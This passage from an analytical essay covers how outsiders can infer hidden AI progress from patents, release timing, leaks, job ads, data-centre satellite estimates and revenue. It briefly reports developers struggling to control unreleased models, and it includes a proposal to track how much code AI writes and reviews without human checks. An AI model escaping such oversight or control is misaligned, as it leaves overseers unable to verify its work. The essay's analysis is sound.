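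Singh and colleagues extended the method to nearly the whole US patent system. They defined a field as the overlap between one class in the American classification and one in the international classification, and kept every overlap with at least 100 patents. This gave 1,757 fields containing 97% of the roughly five million patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015. They used the centrality of each field's own patents three years after grant, and refitted the regression to match.

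The estimated rates, reported as k in percent, run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for network management. The average is 19%, and more than four fifths of fields are below 25%. All 20 of the fastest fields involve software. Data management has an estimated rate of 178%, online commerce 123% and semiconductor devices 43%.

The study lists its largest, fastest and slowest fields, and none of them is labelled as AI. The closest is image analysis, which is grouped with digital watermarking and has an estimated rate of 42%. This is about the same as semiconductor devices and far below the leading software fields. The patents end in 2015, so the estimate describes image analysis before most of the recent progress in AI.

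The highest figures are hard to take literally. A k of 2.288 means that performance grows almost tenfold every year and doubles in under four months. The fastest rate that anyone had measured among the 30 original technologies was 0.651, so the formula is extrapolating far beyond its data. It had also overestimated electronic computation threefold. The ranking of software above hand tools is believable, but the rates themselves may be much too high. (The figures have also shifted. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a top rate of 216%, for a different software field. It adds that the researchers have founded a company to develop the system and applied for a patent on it.)

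The size of a field explained only about 2% of the variation in its estimated rate. This agrees with the earlier finding about patent counts but only weakly confirms it, because the rates are themselves estimated from patents and the shuffling step is designed to remove some of the effects of field size.

### Why the method would miss an AI breakthrough

Citations take years to accumulate. If researchers discover a training method in March 2025 and the patent office grants the patent in autumn 2028, an analyst who measures the patent's centrality in the citation network three years after grant would have a score in autumn 2031, six and a half years after the discovery. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) adjusted PageRank, a score that gives more weight to citations from highly scored patents, for each patent's age. The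 adjusted score identified important individual patents earlier than citation counts did, but they also found that patents collect citations considerably more slowly than scientific papers do.

Using the centrality of cited patents avoids the wait, but a new training method may well cite the same older patents as the method it replaces. X would then hardly change, however much better the new method was.

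A more basic difficulty is that the formula estimates a steady rate over decades. Benson and Magee found that their best predictors still worked with patent data that stopped as much as 12 years earlier. That stability helps someone planning research spending, but a measure that changes so slowly will average away a breakthrough. New fields are also easy to miss. Singh and colleagues left out roughly 10,000 overlaps with fewer than 100 patents each, and they acknowledge that these may contain important emerging technologies.

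The lack of patents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers makes it impossible to compare those developers using the citation network. It is less of a problem for an estimate for AI as a whole, because thousands of other organisations still file patents. However, progress that the frontier developers don't patent affects the network only if others learn of it and build on it in their own patents.

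*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (2024) applies the method to branches of industrial and applied AI because there is no precise way to measure and compare the performance of different AI methods. The lack of such measurements also makes the estimates difficult to check, since the original regression was credible because it matched measured rates.

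### FUSE and the search for emerging technologies

US intelligence agencies have tried to find new technologies before a field has decades of patents. In 2011 their research agency, IARPA, began a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) to develop software that could scan large numbers of scientific papers and patents and point analysts to emerging technologies. FUSE used the text of documents as well as the links between them, because a new idea can appear in the text long before it collects citations.

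*An indicator of technical emergence*, by researchers who helped to design candidate indicators, presents a program for calculating a family of them. The user starts with a set of abstracts on a topic. In the approach that grew out of this work, the software scores the terms in the abstracts for emergence and selects the highest-scoring ones as "frontier" terms, which suggest what is new. It then identifies the organisations, countries and authors that publish or patent most on those terms, which suggests who is working on the new material. It can also flag individual documents rich in frontier terms and compare whole fields.

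There appears to be no public evaluation of how often FUSE was right. It would need to report the system's precision and recall, and how much earlier it found important technologies than human experts did. The papers on the indicators instead contain worked examples, on topics including drug delivery with nanomaterials, dye-sensitised solar cells and big data, which was already well known when the papers appeared. The indicators' developers call the results promising, but a few examples are not enough to calculate those figures.

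An indicator based on vocabulary may show a new technology where only the label has changed. WIPO suspects such a change of label in language-model patents. A program that searches for terms in growing use would also have given the wrong result on Flyorov's evidence, because it would have classed uranium fission as a declining subject.

### Who cites whom across the Pacific

Citations have a direction, so they can help with the question of where progress comes from. Fang and colleagues measured how heavily Chinese and American patents draw on each other. A plain count of citations would mislead, because China's stock of patents has grown so quickly that there is more Chinese work to cite every year. They therefore compared citation rates per available patent:

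propensity = (citations to foreign patents ÷ number of foreign patents) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ number of domestic patents)

Suppose that in one year Chinese AI patents make 1,000 citations to a stock of 5 million US patents and 3,000 to a stock of 3 million Chinese patents. The rates are 0.0002 and 0.001 citations per patent, and the propensity is their ratio, 0.2. A Chinese AI patent is therefore five times as likely to cite a given Chinese patent as a given US one. A propensity of 1 would mean that the two were equally likely to be cited.

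Since about 2005, Chinese and American patents have both become more likely to cite the other country's work, so inventors in the two countries have come to rely on each other more despite political tension. Chinese AI patents cite American work more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less intensively than other American patents do. This imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

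The United States was probably the main source of new ideas in AI during the period the data cover. But the formula corrects for the number of patents and not for their age, which favours the United States because American companies patented AI earlier and early patents on basic techniques attract citations for decades. Language also favours it, since Chinese engineers are more likely to read English than American engineers are to read Chinese. The data end with patents granted in 2023, most of which describe inventions from several years before. They show where Chinese inventors learned, but a country can learn from a rival and then overtake it, so they are weak evidence of who leads now.

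### The dispute over the value of Chinese AI patents

Critics of China's patent boom argue that subsidies and official targets led to many patents for inventions of little value. Fang and colleagues tested this using an established method that estimates a patent's value from unusual movement in its owner's share price around the time of the grant. They reasoned that if Chinese AI patents were filed only to collect subsidies, investors should take little notice of them.

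They found that AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in both China and the United States, and in all seven branches of AI they examined. The premium was especially large for language processing in both countries. Chinese patents of all kinds were worth less on average than American ones. They conclude that the premium is hard to reconcile with the view that subsidies alone drive patenting, at least for publicly listed companies.

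The finding makes it unlikely that all Chinese AI patents are empty, but it doesn't show that they contain good technology. A patent can help a Chinese company qualify for a lower tax rate, which benefits shareholders whatever the patent describes. The comparison also uses simple averages. A 1% rise in the share price is worth far more at Tencent than at a small manufacturer, so the premium could partly reflect the size of the companies that own AI patents. In the United States, the top 1% of owners held about half of all AI patents at the peak in the mid-2010s.

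Researchers cannot use share prices to value the patents of universities or unlisted companies, and state bodies own many of these patents. Fang and colleagues instead looked at whether private Chinese companies cite them, reasoning that a company seeking profit has no use for worthless inventions. They again calculated citation rates per available patent and rescaled them to add up to 1.

| Owner of the cited patent | Score for citations from private Chinese companies' AI patents |
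|---|---|
| Other private companies | 0.467 |
| State-owned companies | 0.321 |
| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 |

The authors add the last two scores to get 0.533 and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on those of other private companies. The sum doesn't support this conclusion, because if private companies ignored ownership, each of the three groups would score 0.333 and the two state groups would together score 0.667. The actual scores mean that private companies cite a given state-owned company's patent about 69% as often as a private company's, and a given university patent about 45% as often. American companies cite a university's AI patent about 90% as often as a company's.

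Private Chinese companies find some useful technology in state-sector patents, so these patents are not all worthless. The low score for universities fits the critics' view better, because officials pressed universities, among other organisations, to file. The critics' evidence on subsidies and quotas explains why many weak patents exist, but it cannot show that strong ones are missing. There could be a few thousand valuable inventions among hundreds of thousands of poor ones, and an average share-price reaction would not reveal how many of each there are.

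## What AI companies' releases and daily operations reveal

Most frontier developers file few patents, but they leave other traces. They release new models, run services that millions of people use every day, advertise jobs, and occasionally publish something by mistake. To infer hidden progress from these traces, an analyst first needs a rough idea of how long a company normally has a capability before outsiders learn of it.

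### Four cases with dates

| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining finishes | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | An early version exists, by November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | Google puts one of its discoveries to work | Google announces the system, May 2025 | Over 12 months |
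| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | Staff start using the model | Anthropic publishes test results, spring 2026 | About 1 month |

The intervals for GPT-4, o1 and Mythos come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Averaging the four intervals would make little sense because each has a different starting point. GPT-4's seven months start at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, when the model still needed further training and testing. The ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, start with a project called Q*, which journalists had heard of by November 2023, and include time spent turning Q* into a product.

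AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of a hidden capability already doing useful work. It is a system in which language models write and improve algorithms, and it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the system, the rule had been "in production for over a year" and was recovering 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. An outsider could hardly have noticed. Google was adding computers all the time, which would have swamped a saving of that size, and a good human engineer might have found the same rule. (The version of AlphaEvolve that found it may also have been weaker than the one Google announced.)

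Anthropic published test results for Mythos without putting the model on general sale. Outsiders therefore knew roughly what it could do, although only selected organisations could use it. An analyst who waited for a public launch would have dated the capability much too late.

### What an insider knows

Buck, the Redwood post's main author, estimated that seeing about 2.5 months into the future would be as useful to him as a job inside a frontier company.

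Buck reached his 2.5-month estimate by considering three kinds of inside knowledge. He thinks employees have the largest advantage on safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and what problems arise when they do. Their advantage on capabilities is smaller than one might expect, because companies now tend to release models soon after testing them. He ranks algorithms last, since outsiders can learn a lot about how training works from open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The estimate is a guess, not a calculation from these judgements, though Buck says the company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

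The figure is also a poor measure of hidden capability, because Buck was weighing information by how much it helps to make AI safe, so a secret leap in mathematics might count for little. He also hears rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so an ordinary analyst presumably knows less than he does. On the other hand, an employee mostly learns the secrets of one company, and not all of those. Buck reckons that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

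He expects the advantage to shrink for a while as competition pushes companies to release sooner, and then perhaps to grow a great deal. If one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it well ahead, it will have less need to release its best models and can keep them for internal use. Two months of secrecy would also hide more progress than it does now, because research would be moving faster.

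By late November 2026, there were signs that the gap had widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. She reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their released ones and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some staff want to deploy future frontier models only internally.

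People who talk to journalists about safety are likely to be among the most worried, and Mills gives no estimate of the gap in months. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. If the released models cannot produce such a proof, it is strong evidence of a gap in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because the company could have given an ordinary model much more computing power or trained it specially for mathematics.

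Three months earlier, the gap at Anthropic looked smaller. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed an internal model stronger than Mythos 5, its top model at the time. The company called the internal model a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. If both accounts are right, the gap grew quickly between August and November.

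That fits Buck's forecast but not his reason for it. He thought a company would hold models back once it was too far ahead to fear its rivals. Mills found two close competitors holding models back at the same time because they had trouble controlling the models. In either case, the capability gap at the end of 2026 is probably more than 2.5 months.

### Why release dates mislead

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.1 followed 98 days later, and GPT-5.2 came 28 days after that. The three models scored 150.0, 149.7 and 153.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It is much more likely that OpenAI made progress throughout this period and chose when to release it than that it made no measurable progress in 98 days and then a good deal in 28.

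Competition probably affected that choice. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, in mid-November. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in December with a "code red" directive to speed up development. A cluster of launches can therefore result from one company's success and its rivals' alarm, without a new breakthrough at any of those rivals.

Safety testing, by contrast, can delay a release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back its Astra model on 10 August. The company had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious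 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Shortages of computing power can also delay a launch. When the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, one worry was that the company lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

Regulation can delay a model's release in one country, making the model look newer there than in another. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

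The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Nine seemed to have a different main cause, such as a lack of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The researchers judged the causes from public sources, and a company has some reason to blame regulators for a product that wasn't ready.

Few of these delays would have misled anyone about the frontier. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model held first place, but European developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the day of the American launch. An analyst can avoid most of the problem by using the earliest release date in any country and through any channel. The study measures delays from the American release, so it cannot detect when a company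 delayed a model everywhere.

### What the open-weight gap can show

Epoch AI also estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

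"Not significantly better" is a lenient test, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the simulated reruns that Epoch uses to represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier.

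Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public results, including most that companies have not released.

The measured gap can even shrink when companies hide their models. Suppose all the closed developers had stopped releasing models on 1 January but kept working at the same pace. Open-weight models, then four months behind, would have matched the best public model by about 1 May, and the measured gap would have fallen to zero. But the open-weight models would still have been four months behind the hidden ones. They would probably have fallen further behind, because many open-weight developers train on the outputs of stronger closed models and can't do that with unreleased ones.

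The gap between the best public model and its downloadable rivals helps show what a company loses by keeping a model secret, but it is almost no guide to how good the hidden models are. If anyone can download a rival to the best public model within four to six months, a company that holds back a slightly better one is giving up an advantage that will soon be gone. A long silence from a company that needs customers makes more sense if the company is far ahead, has a safety problem, or has nothing worth releasing.

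### Unreleased models in public view

AI companies' products offer more specific clues than signs of late-night work at their offices. An old Washington theory holds that a rush of late-night pizza orders near the Pentagon means a military operation is coming. The same idea works poorly for AI companies because their staff work late most weeks of the year, and no one seems to have published a record of how accurate it would have been.

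On public comparison sites such as LM Arena, users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Developers often test models there before release, under invented names. In spring 2024 an unknown entry called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" impressed users. It turned out to be a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. A year later, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, took second place on the same site, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. Meta had tried 27 private variants before that launch. Because developers test so many models this way, most unfamiliar entries are probably minor variants that will never reach the public. A high score may also reflect a pleasant manner more than ability.

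Other enthusiasts search the code of apps and websites, where engineers have to add a new model before customers can select it. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* names some of the accounts that do this, including TestingCatalog and Tibor Blaho. It also describes speculation that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model on some users' accounts. Anthropic released an updated Fable about two weeks later. But in March 2024 search engines briefly listed an OpenAI page for a "GPT-4.5 Turbo", and OpenAI never released a model by that name. A model name found this way may never be released, because companies change names and abandon plans, and engineers add placeholders. Even a correct name shows only that a launch is probably close.

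The way these rumours spread also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Axios describes how one leaker's post passes to a larger account that collects AI gossip, then to investors and commentators who add their own guesses, so twenty accounts may repeat a claim that came from a single source.

Accidental leaks can contain much more. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos on 26 March 2026. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and close to 3,000 unpublished items were in a store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement in which Anthropic wrote that the model had finished training, was expensive to run, and was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities.

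The company confirmed the main points the same day. Selected customers were already testing Mythos, so internal use had presumably begun, and the leak can't have preceded the official test results by much more than a month. The leak was still an excellent signal because it named the company and described the capability. But a draft announcement is also advertising, so an analyst should discount its superlatives.

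Leaked plans are less reliable than leaked descriptions. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI intended to launch a model called Orion by December. The model existed, but OpenAI did not release it until the following February, as GPT-4.5. The plan may have been real when someone leaked it. A company could also plant a false leak to worry a competitor or make people take the next true leak less seriously.

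### Response speed and usage limits

Larger models generate text more slowly on the same chips, so a sudden change in speed might mean a company has quietly switched its users to a different model. Heavy internal use of a new model could also leave less computing capacity for customers, who would notice tighter usage limits and more outages. There seems to be no well-documented case in which speed alone revealed an unreleased model.

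In spring 2026, some developers accused Anthropic of secretly downgrading Opus 4.6, and users ran into usage limits and periodic outages, Axios reported. Anthropic was using Mythos internally for part of that period. Anyone who blamed the problems on a hidden model would have been right that one existed, but mostly by luck, because surging customer demand was enough to explain the strain.

A similar suspicion turned out to be wrong in 2025. Users complained in August and September that Claude's answers had got worse, and many assumed that Anthropic had swapped in a cheaper model. The company traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs.

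### Job advertisements and data labelling

A job advertisement shows what a company wants to do next. It usually appears well before any result, since the company must first hire someone to do the work.

At the end of December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on severe risks from AI. Altman wrote at the time that models were beginning to find critical security vulnerabilities. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which, as Nolan notes, was the first model it had classified as "high capability" for cybersecurity tasks. A reader who took the advertisement seriously had about six weeks' warning. Altman's comment was stronger evidence than the advertisement itself, because without it the obvious explanation would have been that the previous head had left the role.

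OpenAI's recruitment for its "superalignment" team would have been a worse guide to AI capability. In July 2023 the company began hiring researchers to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Someone might reasonably have concluded that OpenAI expected to build such systems soon, and perhaps its leaders did, but it had not built one when it dissolved the team ten months later.

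Job advertisements reflect what a company believes and how much it can spend, and a company that has just raised money will advertise more jobs whatever its models can do. Advertisements also miss some of the most important hires, because companies approach well-known researchers privately. Changes in the type of job advertised are probably the most informative. A company that suddenly wants specialists in a field new to it has at least decided to try something there, though the advertisements don't show whether it has succeeded.

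Recruitment for data labelling, the work of writing and grading examples for models to learn from, can also indicate which skills AI companies are trying to improve. The companies buy much of this work from outside suppliers, who recruit openly. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers to help train its models in financial work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, it advertised the model's improvement on the kind of spreadsheet tasks that junior bankers do. The recruitment news had indicated this skill about two months before the release, although work on the model must have started before the news came out.

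A fall in demand for human experts is harder to interpret. It might be a sign of a major advance, because developers would need fewer experts if AI systems could set and grade their own exercises. But Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, cut 14% of its staff in July 2025 because it had lost business. Meta had just bought 49% of it, and rivals such as Google and OpenAI moved their spending to other suppliers to avoid sharing their plans with a company Meta part-owned. Two months later, xAI laid off about 500 general annotators but said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. An analyst would need to see demand for experts fall at several unconnected suppliers at once before suspecting a breakthrough, and even then the developers might just be short of money.

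### Researchers who fall silent or leave

Flyorov could learn something from the missing fission papers because physicists normally published. Researchers at frontier developers often don't publish, so silence from any one of them is weak evidence, though it can hide important work. Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them.

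Even when a researcher's current work is unpublished, their earlier publications can suggest what it is about. Noam Brown, known for AI systems that plan ahead in poker and the board game Diplomacy, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and said he would try to make those methods general. Fourteen months later OpenAI released o1, to which he had contributed. A reader who knew his work could have guessed the direction of his research at OpenAI, but not whether it would succeed.

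A drop in an organisation's publications can also come from a change of policy. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. Anyone counting its papers that year could have misread a drop caused by the embargo as a sign of a secret project.

Staff departures are easier to see than silence, and commentators often treat them as evidence about the employer. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed the loss of senior researchers, including Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, as a possible sign that Google DeepMind was dropping out of the lead group. It also cited benchmark leaderboards, where Google's best models often ranked outside the top five. Yet by the end of October, Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a new benchmark index, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

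The departures may still hurt Google later, because the people who leave in June have often finished their part of the model that comes out in October. They also have ordinary reasons to go, such as money or a disagreement with a manager. (Google announced Carbon before the public could use it, so here too the launch date would have been a late guide to capability.)

### What disclosure rules let outsiders see

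Many of these signs arise because a company is preparing to release something. A company that never intends to sell a model has no need to put the model's name in an app, test it on a public site or draft an announcement. Anthropic disclosed an internal model of this kind in August 2026, under the name "Model 2". The company used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, but had no plans to release it.

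California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. State officials may therefore know about an unreleased model while outsiders are still searching app code for its name. But the summaries cover risk, and developers need not include how much better the model is than the public ones.

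Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has suggested that companies publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, as summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*. Outsiders could then learn of a capability whether or not the company had decided to sell it, and could compare internal and public scores from the same date.

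Companies would object that the scores help their competitors. They could report to a third party that publishes only an industry-wide figure, but Cotra thinks people would guess which company was behind a jump because there are so few frontier developers. She is also sceptical of confidential reporting to a government agency, the approach SB 53 takes to internal risk assessments. A small agency might lack the technical staff to interpret the evidence quickly, or the standing to persuade the public that something had changed.

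Benchmark scores can also understate differences in capability, because a much better internal model can score only slightly higher than a public model that already scores close to 100%. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities.

Cotra also wants to know how much authority companies give their AI systems. She suggests measuring the share of changes to a company's own code that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This measure has no passing score, and it would rise only as a company relied more on its AI systems without people checking most of the work. A company in a hurry could do that before the systems were reliable enough, so a high figure would need to be accompanied by some evidence that the code still worked.

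## Spending, revenue, jobs and output as evidence

Spending on computers is usually the first economic trace of an AI system, because its developer needs them for training. Revenue follows once customers pay to use the system. Jobs and national output change last, if at all.

### Estimating computing power from outside

Company accounts give the broadest view. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Capital spending covers everything a company builds or buys for long-term use, including Amazon's warehouses.

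Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses national statistics to put US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP. In the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP, only about half the total. Customs records show that AI-related goods rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to research by Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

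None of these totals shows how much computing power a company has in a particular place. Epoch AI estimates that one site at a time, mainly from satellite images, local permits and company statements, as its *Methodology* explains. For example, after reading that Amazon had sites somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. The combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse.

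The cooling units are also the main clue to a site's size. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling outside a building limits how much computing can go on inside:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

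The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the site's power. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. The servers and networking around the chips raise the power needed per chip by a factor of about 1.74, so a site with 500 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw 1.2 kilowatts each would hold about 240,000 chips. At Epoch's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $19 billion.

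Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the imaginary site, that means about 360 to 700 megawatts, or 170,000 to 335,000 chips. The chip range doesn't allow for a wrong guess about the type of chip. The error range may be slightly too narrow, because the researchers adjusted the cooling model using some of the same data they checked it against. Errors can be much larger when they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

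Air-quality permits provide a separate check. A data centre normally needs one because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists how many generators it will have and how powerful they are. Nobody designed these forms to measure AI, so they are a good example of an unobtrusive indicator. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch settled on 147 megawatts per building, after six sources of various kinds gave figures between 139 and 190.

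Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small, or in countries that don't put permits online. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. (The research company SemiAnalysis has its own model based partly on satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it sells the results to companies and does not publish the model.)

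Such rough estimates are good enough for some comparisons. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if Epoch had underestimated Horinger by a factor of 1.4 and overestimated Colossus 2 by the same factor, Horinger would have only about 14% of Colossus 2's capacity. This comparison is weak evidence of China's total capacity, which depends on how many other sites there are.

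### Spending as a record of expectations

A company that had privately made a breakthrough would probably buy more computers, but so would one that feared falling behind or had just raised a lot of money. Because the last two situations are common, a jump in spending is only weak evidence of a breakthrough.

Heavy investment can also be a mistake. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers would need for years, and several of the biggest went bankrupt. According to Furman, the AI buildout is already larger than that boom as a share of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Investors would probably not fund this unless they expected AI to become much more useful, but their expectations are not evidence that it will.

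Spending is better evidence of where a breakthrough could happen. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of connected chips, so a group with a few hundred is unlikely to produce one. Satellite images give early warning because they show land clearing and construction long before the chips arrive. The main difficulty is that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from companies such as Oracle and Amazon and often keep the terms secret, so an analyst may know a building's size, owner and opening date without knowing which developer uses it.

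The size of a site also doesn't show what its computers are used for. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), divides the uses into research, training and inference (running a finished model for its users). The same data centres can do all three, and a company can move chips from one use to another without any change visible by satellite. Detailed electricity readings might help identify inference, since demand from users rises and falls over the day, but permits and photographs don't contain them.

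Spending on computing is also ambiguous evidence of capability. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic may be training much larger models, serving many more customers, or both.

How fast computing appears to be growing depends on the unit. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch also found that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, since running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Money is a worse unit than any of these because some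 of the extra spending went to higher prices instead of more computing. Carollo and colleagues report steep price rises for inputs such as memory chips.

### Revenue as a benchmark

The writer Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is "the hardest to game". A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but persuading thousands of businesses to keep paying for a product that doesn't help them is harder. Todd expects revenue, if anything, to understate AI's value to customers, because competition from open-weight models holds prices down.

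Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google because its AI income is hard to separate from the rest. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter, which means that it tripled in three months. (Annualising raises a quarter's growth to the fourth power, so it magnifies anything unusual about that quarter. If revenue had grown 2.5-fold instead of threefold, the annualised figure would have been 39.)

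A change in market share can produce this acceleration even if the models did not suddenly become more useful. Todd puts OpenAI's long-run growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year from revenue of 9 and another grows tenfold every year from revenue of 1, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. Todd's test was whether Anthropic could keep up its faster growth once it had the larger share and could no longer gain much at OpenAI's expense.

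A change in market share is some evidence of where progress is happening, since customers presumably had a reason to prefer Anthropic. That reason may have been a more capable model, but it could also have been a more convenient product, a lower price or a better sales team.

A breakthrough may not show up in revenue if the developer is short of computing power. A developer with no spare chips can't serve many more customers, however good its new model is, so it can only raise prices or take chips away from research. For this reason, Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep tripling its revenue every quarter. A developer that gave a powerful model to its own researchers might report slower growth, because the researchers would be using chips that could have served customers.

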